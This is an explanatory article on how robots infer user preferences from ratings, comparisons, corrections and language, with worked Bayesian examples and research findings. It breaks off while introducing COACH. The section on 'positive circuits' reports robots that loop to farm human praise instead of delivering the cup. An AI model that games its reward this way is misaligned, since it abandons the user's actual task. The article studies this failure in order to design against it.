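# How robots learn what a user wants from direct feedback, and how the feedback interface affects clarity and ease of use

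## What the robot has to learn, and how a user can tell it

An adaptive robot changes its behaviour to suit its user, so it needs an estimate of what the user wants. The user can tell it directly by pressing a button, giving a score, choosing between two motions, pushing the robot's arm or saying a sentence. Machine learning research provides methods for turning these signals into behaviour, while research on human-robot interaction examines how people give them. The interface is the device, layout, wording and timing through which the robot asks for feedback and the user gives it. Depending on the interface, the same wish can reach the robot as a precise or vague signal and take the user a second or several minutes to express.

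### A full cup and a laptop

Suppose a robot arm has to carry a full cup of coffee across a desk to the user, with an open laptop in between. The straight path over the laptop is the quickest. A path around it takes longer, but a spill would land on the desk instead of the keyboard. The user wants the coffee soon and also wants no spills, so the robot has to learn how this user weighs one against the other. Better motor skill would not help it choose, since a skilled robot could carry out either motion.

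*Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar case, in which a robot arm brings a coffee mug down from a cabinet to a table. The user may object that the arm is tilting the mug so far that coffee will spill, or carrying it too high above the table. Anyone would call the tilt a mistake, but the right height is a matter of taste, so only the user can supply it.

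A rule that a designer sets in advance, such as never moving the arm over a laptop, can stop suiting the user once someone closes the laptop or puts a lid on the cup, or when the user is late for a meeting and would happily take the risk. Users differ in their objectives, as Losey and colleagues point out, and one user's objectives can change from task to task or day to day. Kate Candon, a doctoral student at Yale University who studies human-robot interaction, argues in AIhub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025) that even a perfect robot could not know such preferences beforehand. In her kitchen examples, a person who loves cooking may want the robot only to wash up, while one who hates it may want the robot to cook the whole meal. Some people put the cheese on top of a pizza so that it crisps, and others put it under the vegetables so that it melts.

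Much recent work aims instead at a general-purpose robot that learns from huge recorded datasets and then works without further training. Baraka, Idrees and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Interactive Robot Learning*, worry that this is crowding out research on robots that learn from the people around them. They expect that robots in homes will always meet situations their training did not cover and will always need some tuning to personal preferences. The two approaches are compatible up to a point. Training on data from many homes can give a robot a sensible starting guess, such as that people dislike coffee on their keyboards, but it cannot teach the robot how many extra seconds a particular user will wait on a given morning.

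### Trajectories, features and reward functions

To learn a trade-off, the robot needs a way to represent it. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one motion or one attempt at a task, such as everything the arm does between picking up the cup and putting it down. A feature is a measurable property of a trajectory that the user may care about, such as its speed or the cup's distance from the laptop. A reward function is a rule that gives each trajectory a score and serves as the robot's working model of what the user wants.

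The usual reward function multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. With two features, speed and safety from spills, each scaled from 0 to 1, it reads:

reward = (weight on speed × speed) + (weight on spill safety × spill safety)

Two users can rank the same pair of motions in opposite orders, as the invented numbers below show. The cautious user weights speed at 0.3 and spill safety at 0.7, while the hurried user weights them at 0.8 and 0.2.

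| Motion | Speed | Spill safety | Reward, cautious user | Reward, hurried user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight over the laptop | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| Slow detour | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The robot can compute the speed and spill-safety columns, but it lacks the weights, which exist only in the user's head. Learning what the user wants means estimating those weights. Losey and colleagues write the weights as θ and the features as φ, so the reward at each moment of the task is θ · φ. They subtract a penalty that grows with the square of the force the user applies to the arm. A robot that maximises the result tries to do the task as the user likes it and to spare the user from having to intervene.

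A robot can learn only the preferences that its list of features can express. If it measures only speed and the tilt of the cup, no choice of weights can express the wish to keep coffee away from a laptop, however much feedback the user gives. *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* (2022) describes how a system designer traditionally fixes the list by hand before the robot meets any user. It proposes that people teach the robot the features themselves, such as distance to a laptop or the orientation of a cup, before the robot learns any task that uses them. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) argues more generally that the aspects of a task a robot represents should match those people care about, and that researchers should work on this match as a goal of its own. For example, a robot that represents only efficiency of movement and a mug's orientation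 might be able to carry the mug across the room but still miss what matters to its owner.

### Explicit feedback, implicit feedback and demonstration

Explicit feedback is a signal the user gives on purpose to tell the robot what they want or how it did. Candon's example is a pair of buttons for "good job" and "bad job". Implicit feedback is behaviour the user does not mean as a message but from which the robot may still infer something. Candon describes someone who takes an object the robot hands them and sets it aside, which suggests it was the wrong object for that moment.

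Implicit feedback requires no effort from the user, but it is hard to interpret. In an online study, Candon recorded people's faces while they played a version of the video game Space Invaders alongside a computer-controlled partner, and she could predict fairly well from their reactions which behaviour they preferred in the partner. But some of the strongest reactions had nothing to do with the partner. One player looked confused and upset because she had just lost a life for the first time, and a system that treated every frown as criticism would have misinterpreted her reaction. Candon told AIhub that she combined implicit signals with explicit ones because implicit signals alone were difficult to rely on.

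Some feedback is hard to classify as explicit or implicit. Candon notes that "good job, robot" may mean the opposite when said sarcastically. Losey and colleagues describe pushes on a robot's arm as implicit communication, although they also treat them as intentional. A user who pushes the arm to change what the robot does is giving explicit feedback as defined above.

Explicit feedback comes in four main formats:

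- In a rating, the user judges one motion, with a good/bad button or a number.
- In a comparison, the user sees two or more motions and picks the better one or puts them in order.
- In a correction, the user changes what the robot is doing, most directly by pushing or guiding its arm.
- In language feedback, the user says or types what was wrong or what they want, such as "keep it away from my laptop".

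Baraka and colleagues call ratings "evaluation" and comparisons "ranking". They treat language separately because one sentence can combine several other signals, such as praise, correction and instruction, and can also give the reason for them.

In a demonstration, the user performs the task, or steers the robot through all of it, and the robot tries to work out what made that performance good. Feedback responds to something the robot has done or proposes to do. A demonstration requires a person who can do the task, but someone who cannot lift a full cup, or does not know how to steer an arm with seven joints, can still say which of two motions they prefer. However, a demonstration contains a complete example of acceptable behaviour, while a correction deals with one fault and may leave the rest of the motion unexamined.

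Companies are testing humanoid robots in homes in late 2026, and some of the robots still depend on remote operators. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* (2026) reports that Tau Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, cleans customers' homes with humanoids that technicians in virtual-reality goggles supervise and steer. The company says its robot can already vacuum and mop unaided, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026). In *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials*, Shen and Du (2026) reported that the Chinese company GigaAI showed its SeeLight S1 preparing breakfast on a spoken request in a model apartment in June and planned trials in ordinary homes from the third quarter. 1X plans to deliver its first NEO humanoids to private customers by the end of the year,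 according to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*.

Tau also uses the video from its cleanings to train later models, according to MarketWatch's *Can a $55,000 robot load the dishwasher?* (2026). Such recordings can teach a robot how to wipe a counter, but a pilot controls the robot in them, not the user, so the robot has to learn the user's preferences some other way.

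### The feedback loop

Learning from feedback runs in a loop. The robot acts, say by carrying the cup straight over the laptop. The interface then gives the user something to respond to, which may be a question on a screen, a replay of two motions side by side or the moving arm within reach. The user responds, and the robot updates its estimate of the user's weights, favouring those that best explain the response. It then plans its next motion with the new estimate.

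The robot learns what the user wants only through what the interface records, such as a button press, the position of a slider or a sensor reading. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2025) calls this a measurement. It depends on the state of the user, who may be tired or may not know what the robot can do, and on the information and controls the interface offers at that moment. For example, a user who would prefer a third path, slow over the bare desk and fast everywhere else, cannot say so on a screen with two buttons.

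Many robot arms respond safely to a push without learning from it. Under impedance control, which Losey and colleagues call the most prevalent approach to physical contact, the arm follows its planned path but gives way to the user's force like a spring, then returns to the plan when the user lets go. Someone who pushes the cup away from the laptop will therefore see it drift back and have to push again. A robot that learns treats the push as evidence about its reward function, updates its estimate, and changes the rest of the motion. It can also apply what it learned elsewhere. For example, if the user has moved the arm closer to one table, a robot that has learned to value closeness will go closer to a second table too.

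The robot also influences the user. Under Baraka and colleagues' definition, interactive robot learning requires that the robot gets better at its task through the interaction and that its actions or messages affect what the person tells it. One of their examples is a kitchen robot that asks for a demonstration when it has to use an unfamiliar tool. Depending on what it asks and when, a robot can steer the user towards informative answers or waste the user's time.

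### Clarity and ease of use

An interface has to meet two demands, clarity and ease of use. Clarity is how much each piece of feedback reduces the robot's uncertainty about what the user wants. Ease of use is how little time and effort the user needs to give that feedback, and how little frustration it causes.

In the cup example, clarity can be measured by how far an answer narrows the possible weights. Suppose the robot knows only that the two weights add up to 1, and asks the user to choose between the motions in the table. If the user picks the detour and answers reliably, the weight on speed must be below about 0.55, because the straight path would score better at any higher value. That rules out nearly half of the possibilities. If the robot had shown only the detour and the user had pressed "good", the robot would know less, because the user may have liked the wide berth around the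 laptop or may just have been glad to get the coffee. The instruction "Keep it away from my laptop" identifies the relevant feature but not how long a delay the user will accept. A push away from the laptop shows which way the user wants the cup to move, but it may also tip the cup by accident, and the robot must not conclude from this that the user likes a tilted cup.

The two demands can conflict because people benefit from expressive ways of communicating, as Metz and colleagues put it, while the learning algorithm needs input that it can translate into a change in its model. A button press is quick to give and trivial to process, but it carries little detail. A correction is more specific, but Baraka and colleagues note that it requires the user to identify the error accurately.

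Even pressing a button can be too much for a busy user. In a laboratory study that Candon described to AIhub, people played Space Invaders with Nao, a small humanoid robot, and could give it positive or negative feedback during the game. They gave little feedback because they were concentrating on playing. Reminders could encourage more, but constant reminders would annoy the players and might make them play worse.

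The user's total effort depends on how many answers the robot needs, as well as how hard each one is to give. If each button press teaches the robot very little, the user has to press many times, which may take more effort than one well-chosen correction. Candon doubts that people will put up with methods that need a lot of interaction. She says a user who is still explaining on the third day that the blankets go on the couch will stop using the robot.

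Feedback can sometimes be made clearer without making it harder to give. If a robot asks the user to choose between two nearly identical motions, the user will struggle to tell them apart, and the choice will give the robot little information. Baraka and colleagues give the example of an exoskeleton, a powered frame that helps its wearer walk, which has to find the most comfortable gait. If it offers two bad gaits, the wearer struggles to compare them. Choosing better options to compare would help both the wearer and the robot.

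The force penalty of Losey and colleagues measures how hard the user pushes, but not boredom or the mental work of deciding what to say. Researchers therefore often use standard questionnaires to ask users how easy an interface is. In the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), people rate a task they have just done for mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. In the System Usability Scale, they rate how far they agree with ten short statements about a system, and their answers are converted into a score from 0 to 100. Both questionnaires measure only the user's experience. A person can find an interface effortless while the robot learns almost nothing from it, so a study of clarity also has to check how well the robot's estimate matches what the user wanted.

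## How feedback becomes an estimate of the user's wishes

A robot estimates a user's weights by working out which ones would make the user's answer likely. The standard method adds to the reward function a choice model, which predicts how a user with given wishes would answer, and a rule for inferring the wishes from the answer. This method is still used for robot arms that move objects around a table, as in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026).

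### Predicting an answer from the user's wishes

The reward of a whole trajectory is R = θ · Φ, where θ is the weights, as before, and Φ is the features of the whole trajectory. A simplified version of the coffee example has two motions and two features, speed and distance from the laptop. Fast-and-near has the features (1, 0) and slow-and-far has (0, 1). The user is either hurried, with weights (3, 1), or cautious, with weights (1, 3), and the robot initially gives each possibility a probability of one half. A hurried user gets a reward of 3 from fast-and-near and 1 from slow-and-far. These rewards are reversed for a cautious user.

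If users always chose the motion with the higher reward, one answer would settle the matter. Real users press the wrong button, look away during a replay or misjudge a distance on a screen. The choice model therefore predicts probabilities:

P(option) = exp(β × R(option)) ÷ (sum of exp(β × R) over all the options)

Here exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x, so the probability of an option grows exponentially with its reward. The number β is the consistency coefficient, which most papers call the rationality coefficient. When β is 0 the user picks at random, and when β is large the user picks the best option almost every time. With β = 1, a cautious user picks slow-and-far with probability exp(3) ÷ (exp(3) + exp(1)), or 0.88, and with β = 0.5 the probability is 0.73.

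Psychologists and economists used this formula long before roboticists did. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give one justification for it. Suppose the user settles for options that are good enough, so that on average their choices fall short of the best by some fixed amount. Many patterns of choice fit that description, but the exponential one adds the fewest assumptions about the user. The larger the shortfall, the smaller β is.

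The value of β can be interpreted only once the scale of the weights is fixed. Doubling every weight and halving β doesn't change the probabilities, so an erratic user with strong preferences looks the same as a steadier user whose preferences are half as strong. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) fix the scale by allowing only weight vectors of length 1.

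### Working backwards with Bayes' rule

The robot's belief is the probability it assigns to each possible θ. Bayes' rule updates the belief after an answer:

new belief in θ ∝ P(answer, if θ were true) × old belief in θ

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and the robot rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the user picks slow-and-far. At β = 1, a cautious user would pick this with probability 0.88 and a hurried user with probability 0.12. The robot initially considered the two types equally likely, so its belief that the user is cautious rises from 0.50 to 0.88. At β = 0.5, the same answer raises it only to 0.73, because a hurried user would give that answer more than a quarter of the time.

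A second vote for slow-and-far at β = 1 would raise the belief to 0.98, while a vote for fast-and-near instead would return it to 0.50. The robot can act before it is certain. After one answer, its average estimate of the weights is about (1.2, 2.8), which is enough to make it carry the cup round the laptop.

Real tasks have more than two candidate users because the weights can take any value. For some kinds of feedback, the sum in the choice model also runs over every trajectory the arm could follow. The robot therefore has to approximate. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) represents the robot's belief as a collection of sampled weight vectors. To learn from demonstrations, Bobu and colleagues replaced the full set of trajectories with a sample of 1,500 and checked a fixed list of weights. This was too slow for learning while a person pushed the moving arm, so they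 used a simpler calculation for pushes.

### Putting a number on clarity

Information theory can give clarity a number, because it measures uncertainty in bits. A 50–50 question holds one bit of uncertainty and a settled one holds none. The information gain of a query is the expected drop:

information gain = H(θ) − average of H(θ after the answer)

H stands for entropy, the amount of uncertainty in bits, and the average is over the answers the user might give. In the example, the robot starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. After an answer at β = 1, it has 0.53 bits left, so the answer provided 0.47 bits of information. The table gives the result for other values of β.

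| β | Belief that the user is cautious, after a vote for slow-and-far | Information in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.16 bits |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.47 bits |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.87 bits |

Bıyık and colleagues rewrite information gain as the robot's uncertainty about what the user will answer, minus the user's uncertainty when answering. In the example, the robot cannot predict the answer at all, so its uncertainty is 1 bit. A user with β = 1 answers somewhat inconsistently, which subtracts 0.53 bits. Robots often use information gain to decide which motions to show, but it can also be used to compare interfaces.

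Suppose one interface shows the two motions as small, blurry clips and gets answers with β = 0.5, while another shows them at full size from a good angle and gets answers with β = 1. Four answers through the blurry interface carry 0.48 bits in total, about as much as one answer through the sharp one. Better clips therefore save the user three questions out of four. Even if the user watched more carefully and took twice as long over each answer, they would spend half as much time in total.

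### Ratings, pushes and sentences as choices

The formula describes a choice among options with known rewards. That fits a comparison, but a push or a sentence has no reward of its own. Jeon and colleagues proposed a framework called reward-rational choice that covers these too. For each kind of feedback, the designer defines a choice set, which contains everything the user could have given, and a grounding, which maps each option to a trajectory or a distribution over trajectories that the reward function can score. The choice model and Bayes' rule then apply unchanged.

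| Format | What the user could have given | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Either of the two motions on offer | That motion |
| Rating with two buttons | "Good" or "bad" | For "good", the robot's motion; for "bad", the motion the user had expected |
| Correction | Any push on the arm | The planned path, bent by that push |
| Language | Any instruction in the robot's repertoire | All the trajectories that obey it, each equally likely |

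A push moves the arm at one moment, but the user presumably wants to change more of the path than that one point. The grounding therefore keeps the start and end of the motion fixed and spreads the displacement smoothly between them. The robot compares the resulting path with the paths that other pushes would have produced, and favours weights under which the user's path scores well against those alternatives.

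When the feedback is language, the robot averages the reward over every trajectory that obeys the instruction. The choice set matters because the robot can also learn from instructions the user could have given but didn't. In an example from Jeon and colleagues, a robot told "Do not go into the water" could obey by never moving. But a user who wanted it to stay still would have said so, and a robot that compares the instruction with the alternatives will move but stay on dry land.

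The two rating buttons need the strangest grounding, since "bad" stands for the motion the user expected, which may exist only in the user's imagination. Jeon and colleagues chose this grounding because experiments show that people reward and punish a robot relative to what they expected of it. If the user expected slow-and-far and presses "bad" on seeing fast-and-near, the robot learns exactly as much as if the user had compared the two and chosen slow-and-far, provided it knows what the user expected. Usually it has to guess. Numerical scores are even harder to interpret. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) grounds every score to the one trajectory the user saw, so the choice formula alone cannot distinguish a 2 from a 9, and the method needs extra constraints to make use of the number. Other methods skip the reward function and treat a button press as a direct judgement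 of the robot's last action.

A stop button also fits the framework. The user can press it or do nothing, and pressing it stands for a trajectory in which the robot freezes in place. Jeon and colleagues add that the user's choice of feedback format is informative, since someone who presses the stop button has decided that pushing the robot would not be enough.

The framework also lets a robot combine feedback formats, each with its own β, by multiplying the probabilities of all the answers. Suppose the user picks slow-and-far on a screen (β = 1) and later pushes the arm along the fast path over the laptop (β = 0.5, because pushes are imprecise). If the push is treated as a choice between the same two motions, the robot's belief that the user is cautious is 0.73. If the push had agreed with the comparison, the belief would be 0.95. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the user's mistakes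 are independent of each other. A user who has mixed up the left and right replay windows will make the same mistake every time, and the robot will become more certain of the wrong preference with each answer.

Researchers still build on this framework. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses it for demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and stops. *MAVRL* (2026) learns one reward function from several kinds of feedback and simulates users whose β differs between demonstrations and comparisons.

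*Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa, 2021) offers an alternative to probabilities by turning each piece of feedback into a penalty on the actions that conflict with it. For example, when a simulated teacher tells a small robotic car to avoid doors, actions that keep farther from doors than the one the car chose get no penalty, and the rest get a penalty of 100. The robot then adjusts its weights a little to reduce the penalties. The proof that this works assumes only that the feedback points roughly in the right direction. A number α between 0 and 1 describes how well it does so, and the guarantee weakens in proportion to 1/α, although nobody can measure α in practice. The method is simple and accepts almost any signal, but it keeps a single estimate of the weights and no record of how sure the robot is, so it cannot calculate how much information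 an answer provides.

### When the robot misjudges how consistent the user is

Many systems set β to 1 for every user and every format, often by leaving it out of the formula. Suppose the true value is 0.5. After one answer, the robot's belief in the weights that answer favors is 0.88 when it should be 0.73. Since 27% of this user's answers favor the wrong weights, the robot will often be confident in the wrong weights. Setting β too low wastes the user's time with extra questions. If the robot must be 95% sure before it stops asking, it needs two matching answers when it assumes β = 1 and three when it assumes 0.5.

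Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found that setting β too high did much more harm than setting it too low. They simulated users who gave demonstrations, comparisons and stop signals in small grid worlds. When the users were erratic, a robot that assumed β = 1 learned much less well than one that first estimated β from data, and the estimate worked nearly as well as the true value. The researchers explain that if a user never makes mistakes, the true weights remain among the best explanations of the answers whatever β the robot assumes. But if the user makes a mistake, the probability of that answer under the true weights shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises, so the robot's estimate moves sharply away from those weights.

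A more recent paper, *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), reports a similar result for learning from demonstrations. With little data, its method did best when it assumed the demonstrator was less consistent than they really were. Home robots are designed to work with little data about their users, because every answer takes effort, so a cautious guess at β seems the sensible default.

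A low guess of β can still mislead a robot that chooses which feedback format to ask for. Ghosal and colleagues simulated users who were excellent at comparisons (β = 10) and poor at demonstrations (β = 0.1). A robot that assumed β = 1 for both underrated the comparisons, so it asked for the wrong feedback. Even when β was the same for every format, demonstrations were the most informative format for consistent users (high β), while comparisons were more informative for erratic ones (low β). A person giving a demonstration chooses among a vast number of trajectories, and a careless person will probably pick one that reveals little. A comparison can limit the choice to two informative options.

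To estimate β, Ghosal and colleagues gave the user a known goal, collected feedback for it, and found the β that best explained the answers. In their study, participants gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five goals, using controls made slippery so that demonstrating would be hard. Estimating β improved what the robot learned from demonstrations but made no difference to comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the robot could choose between the two formats. The evidence is thin, since it comes from seven people steering through a grid on a screen. This calibration also takes the user's time and assumes that people are as consistent when pursuing an assigned goal as when pursuing their own. The researchers acknowledge that the robot chose between formats without considering how long each answer took or how tiring it was.

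The coefficient β describes random errors, but people also err in predictable ways. Ghosal and colleagues simulated users who cared too much about immediate rewards, users who focused on the most intense moment of a trajectory, and users who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. Fitting β helped with the first two biases but not the third. Even where it helped, the robot often learned much less than it would have with an accurate model of the bias. Metz and colleagues raise the more basic doubt that there may be no true reward function to find where people's judgements are subjective and inconsistent.

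Researchers have since let β vary more finely. According to the statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), developers who train language models on many people's judgements commonly handle differences in reliability by giving each person a separate β. A household robot could do the same for each family member.

Horter, Markham and colleagues also work with language models, and in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) they set β separately for each answer. A second language model estimates the probability that a person's choice reflects a known bias, such as clinging to a first impression, and β falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as that probability rises. They trained models on data in which biased choices outnumbered sound ones by three to one, and the adjustment made the models more likely to prefer the unbiased response. Their test questions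 had correct answers, but how high a robot should carry a mug is a matter of taste, so a judge looking for errors would have little evidence to use.

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) go further and give each feature its own β in each query. Someone who demonstrates how to carry a mug may pay attention to the laptop and forget the people nearby. The robot works out from the demonstrations which features the user neglected, discards its inferences about them, and asks the user to compare two motions. It also tells the user which features to focus on, and its choice model sets β to zero for all the others. In simulation, discarding the unreliable inferences improved on the standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a user study, discarding these inferences and telling users which features to focus on each improved the robot's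 estimate significantly, and each made the other more effective.

Most of this research treats β as a property of the user that the robot has to discover. In the study by Merker and colleagues, the interface partly determines β, because one sentence on the screen changes what the answer is about. Such a message can also make the answer less informative. If the robot in the coffee example tells the user to consider only the distance from the laptop, a hurried user will probably choose slow-and-far too, since both kinds of user like some distance. The answer then raises the robot's belief that the user is cautious from 0.50 to only 0.57, whereas an ordinary comparison would have raised it to 0.88. Directing the user's attention helps when the user would otherwise have overlooked the feature, but it is a poor way to learn how the user trades one feature against another.

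### When the robot assumes the wrong alternatives

A robot interprets a user's choice by comparing it with the options the user turned down, so it can misread the choice if it is wrong about which options the user considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also saw a cheaper, larger packet will conclude that they like flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

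The same thing can happen when a user compares two replays on a screen. A user who watches only one replay and presses the button beneath it has not made a choice, so the robot's belief should stay at 0.50, but the robot raises it to 0.88. In a comparison, the robot at least has a record of the options it showed, whereas with a push it has to assume which other pushes were possible, and someone in a wheelchair may be able to reach the arm from only one side.

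Freedman and colleagues tested the effect in simulated grid worlds with patches of lava, where the user demonstrated the best path available to them and the robot assumed a different set of available paths. The average loss was largest, at about 2.1 units of reward, when the best path overall was in the robot's set but not the user's, and the user also had paths that the robot did not know about. Other types of mismatch had average losses of 0.2 or less. In the worst cases, the user had only terrible paths to choose from and picked the least terrible. If every alternative in the robot's set was shorter and crossed less lava, the robot concluded that the user preferred long paths through lava, when the user wanted the opposite.

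When the robot's set contained everything the user could do and more, including the best path, the mismatch helped slightly on average. Freedman and colleagues therefore advise designers to assume a large set of alternatives when in doubt. They drew most of their sets at random and tested only demonstrations, so it is unknown how well the advice applies to pushes or sentences. The one mismatch they modelled on a real human habit was harmful. The simulated user considered only paths that ended at the goal, while the robot's set also included paths that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. This small difference led the robot to learn badly wrong weights.

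### When the robot lacks the feature the user cares about

If the user cares about something that none of the robot's features measures, the method still picks the best explanation those features allow, which may be wrong. Clear, consistent answers can then make the robot more confident in the wrong explanation. Suppose the user is in a hurry but also wants the cup kept level, and picks the slow-and-far motion three times in a row because it is smoother. A robot whose only features are speed and distance from the laptop would then assign a 99.8% probability, at β = 1, to the user being cautious about the laptop.

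Bobu and colleagues showed the same error on a real robot arm. Users pushed the arm to keep a cup upright, but the robot's model included only distance from the table. Every push to straighten the cup also moved the arm up or down a little. The robot treated these movements as instructions about height, and its path began to oscillate.

Their remedy is to estimate β afresh for each push. If none of the robot's features explains a push well, β comes out low and the robot should learn little from it. They judge this by wasted effort:

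estimated β = k ÷ (2λ × (|u|² − |u*|²))

Here u is the user's push and u* is the gentlest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount. The number k counts the dimensions of the push, and λ measures how much users dislike effort. Someone who wants the arm nearer the table will push it straight down, so u is close to u* and the estimate of β is high. Twisting the gripper to level the cup takes far more effort than the small change in height required, so the estimate is low. The researchers had used earlier pushes with a known purpose to measure which values of β to expect when the robot has the relevant feature and when it lacks it. The robot uses these values to calculate the probability that it has the relevant feature, and scales its update accordingly.

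Twelve people tested the method on four household tasks, correcting the height of a cup or its tilt. In two of the tasks, the robot lacked the relevant feature, and estimating β brought its motion significantly closer to the one it was meant to learn than using a fixed β did. In the other two, there was no significant difference, so estimating β did no measurable harm when the robot had the right feature. Participants also reported fewer unwanted changes to parts of the motion that were already right, but they did not rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This makes sense because a robot that ignores a push its features can't account for avoids some unwanted changes but still leaves the cup tilted. The experimenters showed each participant the motion to teach, so the study measured how well the robot learned an assigned preference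 rather than the participant's own.

A low β can mean that the user is clumsy or that the robot lacks a feature, and one push is often too little to tell which. Sometimes a missing feature produces no warning. Bobu and colleagues asked twelve people to guide the arm so that the cup stayed away from their body, a feature the robot did not have. Some paths from one starting position also happened to avoid a laptop, and the robot confidently inferred from these that the user wanted to protect the laptop. Paths from another starting position had no such second explanation, and the robot correctly had low confidence in its interpretation. Feedback from varied situations can expose the error, but it requires the user to give more feedback.

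A feature can also be present but too narrow. A robot that has learned to avoid laptops may still carry coffee over a phone, even though the user wanted to protect all electronics. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* points out that reweighting features cannot fix this. More demonstrations are an inefficient fix because one trajectory fits many possible sets of features. Naming the missing feature in a sentence is easier for the user.

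## Approval buttons and ratings

The simplest interface for explicit feedback is two buttons marked "good" and "bad". The user doesn't have to name a feature or touch the arm, and the same buttons work for any task. Most methods that use this feedback learn which action the user approves of in each state, rather than estimating weights for whole trajectories. A state is the robot's current situation, and an action is one small step, such as moving the gripper a few centimetres to the left.

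### Predicting the user's approval

The best-known of these methods is TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, divide the method, which they developed, into three steps:

1. The robot works out which actions a press refers to. People react late, so TAMER divides each press among the actions the robot took a moment earlier, in proportion to how likely each one was to have prompted it.
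2. The robot fits a model to these shares. The model predicts how much approval the user would give to any action in any state, including states the robot has not yet met.
3. The robot takes the action with the highest predicted approval.

Suppose the arm in the coffee example takes an action every 0.2 seconds, and users press the button between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds after the event they are judging. Three actions fall within that window, so each gets a third of the point. If the arm turned left, sped up and tilted the cup before the user pressed "bad", the robot marks down all three actions equally. It can identify the tilt as the problem only after more presses, once the tilt is the only action that has come before every "bad". A single press therefore has low clarity even when the user knows exactly what was wrong.

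Even with only two keys, users can show how strongly they feel. In Knox and Stone's experiments, one key counted as +1 and the other as −1, and the researchers told users that pressing faster meant stronger feedback.

### How a robot can learn to loop for praise

TAMER uses only the approval it predicts for the next action. Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, also counts later reward. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets the weight of that reward, so a point that arrives t steps from now counts as γ^t points. Designers who write the reward themselves rarely set γ below 0.9. A robot that treats each "good" as a point of reward and maximises the total may never finish the task.

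Suppose the arm is five steps from the user. The user gives +1 for each of the first four steps forward and +10 when the cup arrives, which ends the task. When the arm moves back a step, the user presses nothing while waiting to see what it is doing. The arm can deliver the cup, or it can step forward and back forever and collect a point on every second step.

| Discount factor γ | Value of delivering the cup | Value of stepping forward and back for ever |
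|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 10.0 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 13.5 | 50.3 |

At γ = 0.99, the loop is worth almost four times as much as the delivery. Delivery would become the better choice only if the user pressed "good" 49 times when the cup arrived. TAMER in effect sets γ to 0, so it compares one point for stepping forward with none for stepping back, and the robot keeps stepping forward until it delivers the cup.

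Knox and Stone call such loops positive circuits, and found them in real feedback. They took models of approval from 19 people who had trained a simulated car to climb a hill, and had a learning program maximise the predicted approval. At γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance. The researchers then asked crowdworkers to teach a simulated robot to find water in a maze, using different values of γ. Nearly 87% of these users created at least one loop with more praise than criticism. Robots with γ at 0.9 or above reached the water significantly less often than robots with γ at 0. Users with a high-γ robot had to criticise it to make progress, and one reported that only the punishment key worked.

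Ignoring the future also causes problems. The user has to approve every step of the route, and the robot never learns that the water is the goal, so it cannot find another way when something blocks the path. Knox and Stone therefore tried sending the robot back to the start each time it reached the water, so that praise could continue. Robots then did well at every γ below 1, and those with a high γ coped better when the maze changed. But the problem returned when the robot could update its estimates only for states close to its current one, which is a common limitation in larger tasks.

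### Approval as a comparison with usual behaviour

TAMER also assumes that an action deserves the same approval whenever the robot does it. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), using a virtual dog that had to reach a yellow square without crossing green ones. They told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and it behaved accordingly for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the same "alright" route, which avoided the green squares but was longer than necessary. Participants rated each step on a slider from −50 to 50. The first step of that route received an average of +9.8 from people whose dog had been bad, −18.3 from those whose dog had been alright and −10.8 from those whose dog had been good. People praised the step when it improved on the dog's earlier behaviour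 and criticised it otherwise, which fits the grounding that Jeon and colleagues chose for "bad".

MacGlashan and colleagues built this habit into COACH, or Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. It interprets feedback as an estimate of the advantage of an action:

advantage = value of the action − average value of what the robot usually does in that state

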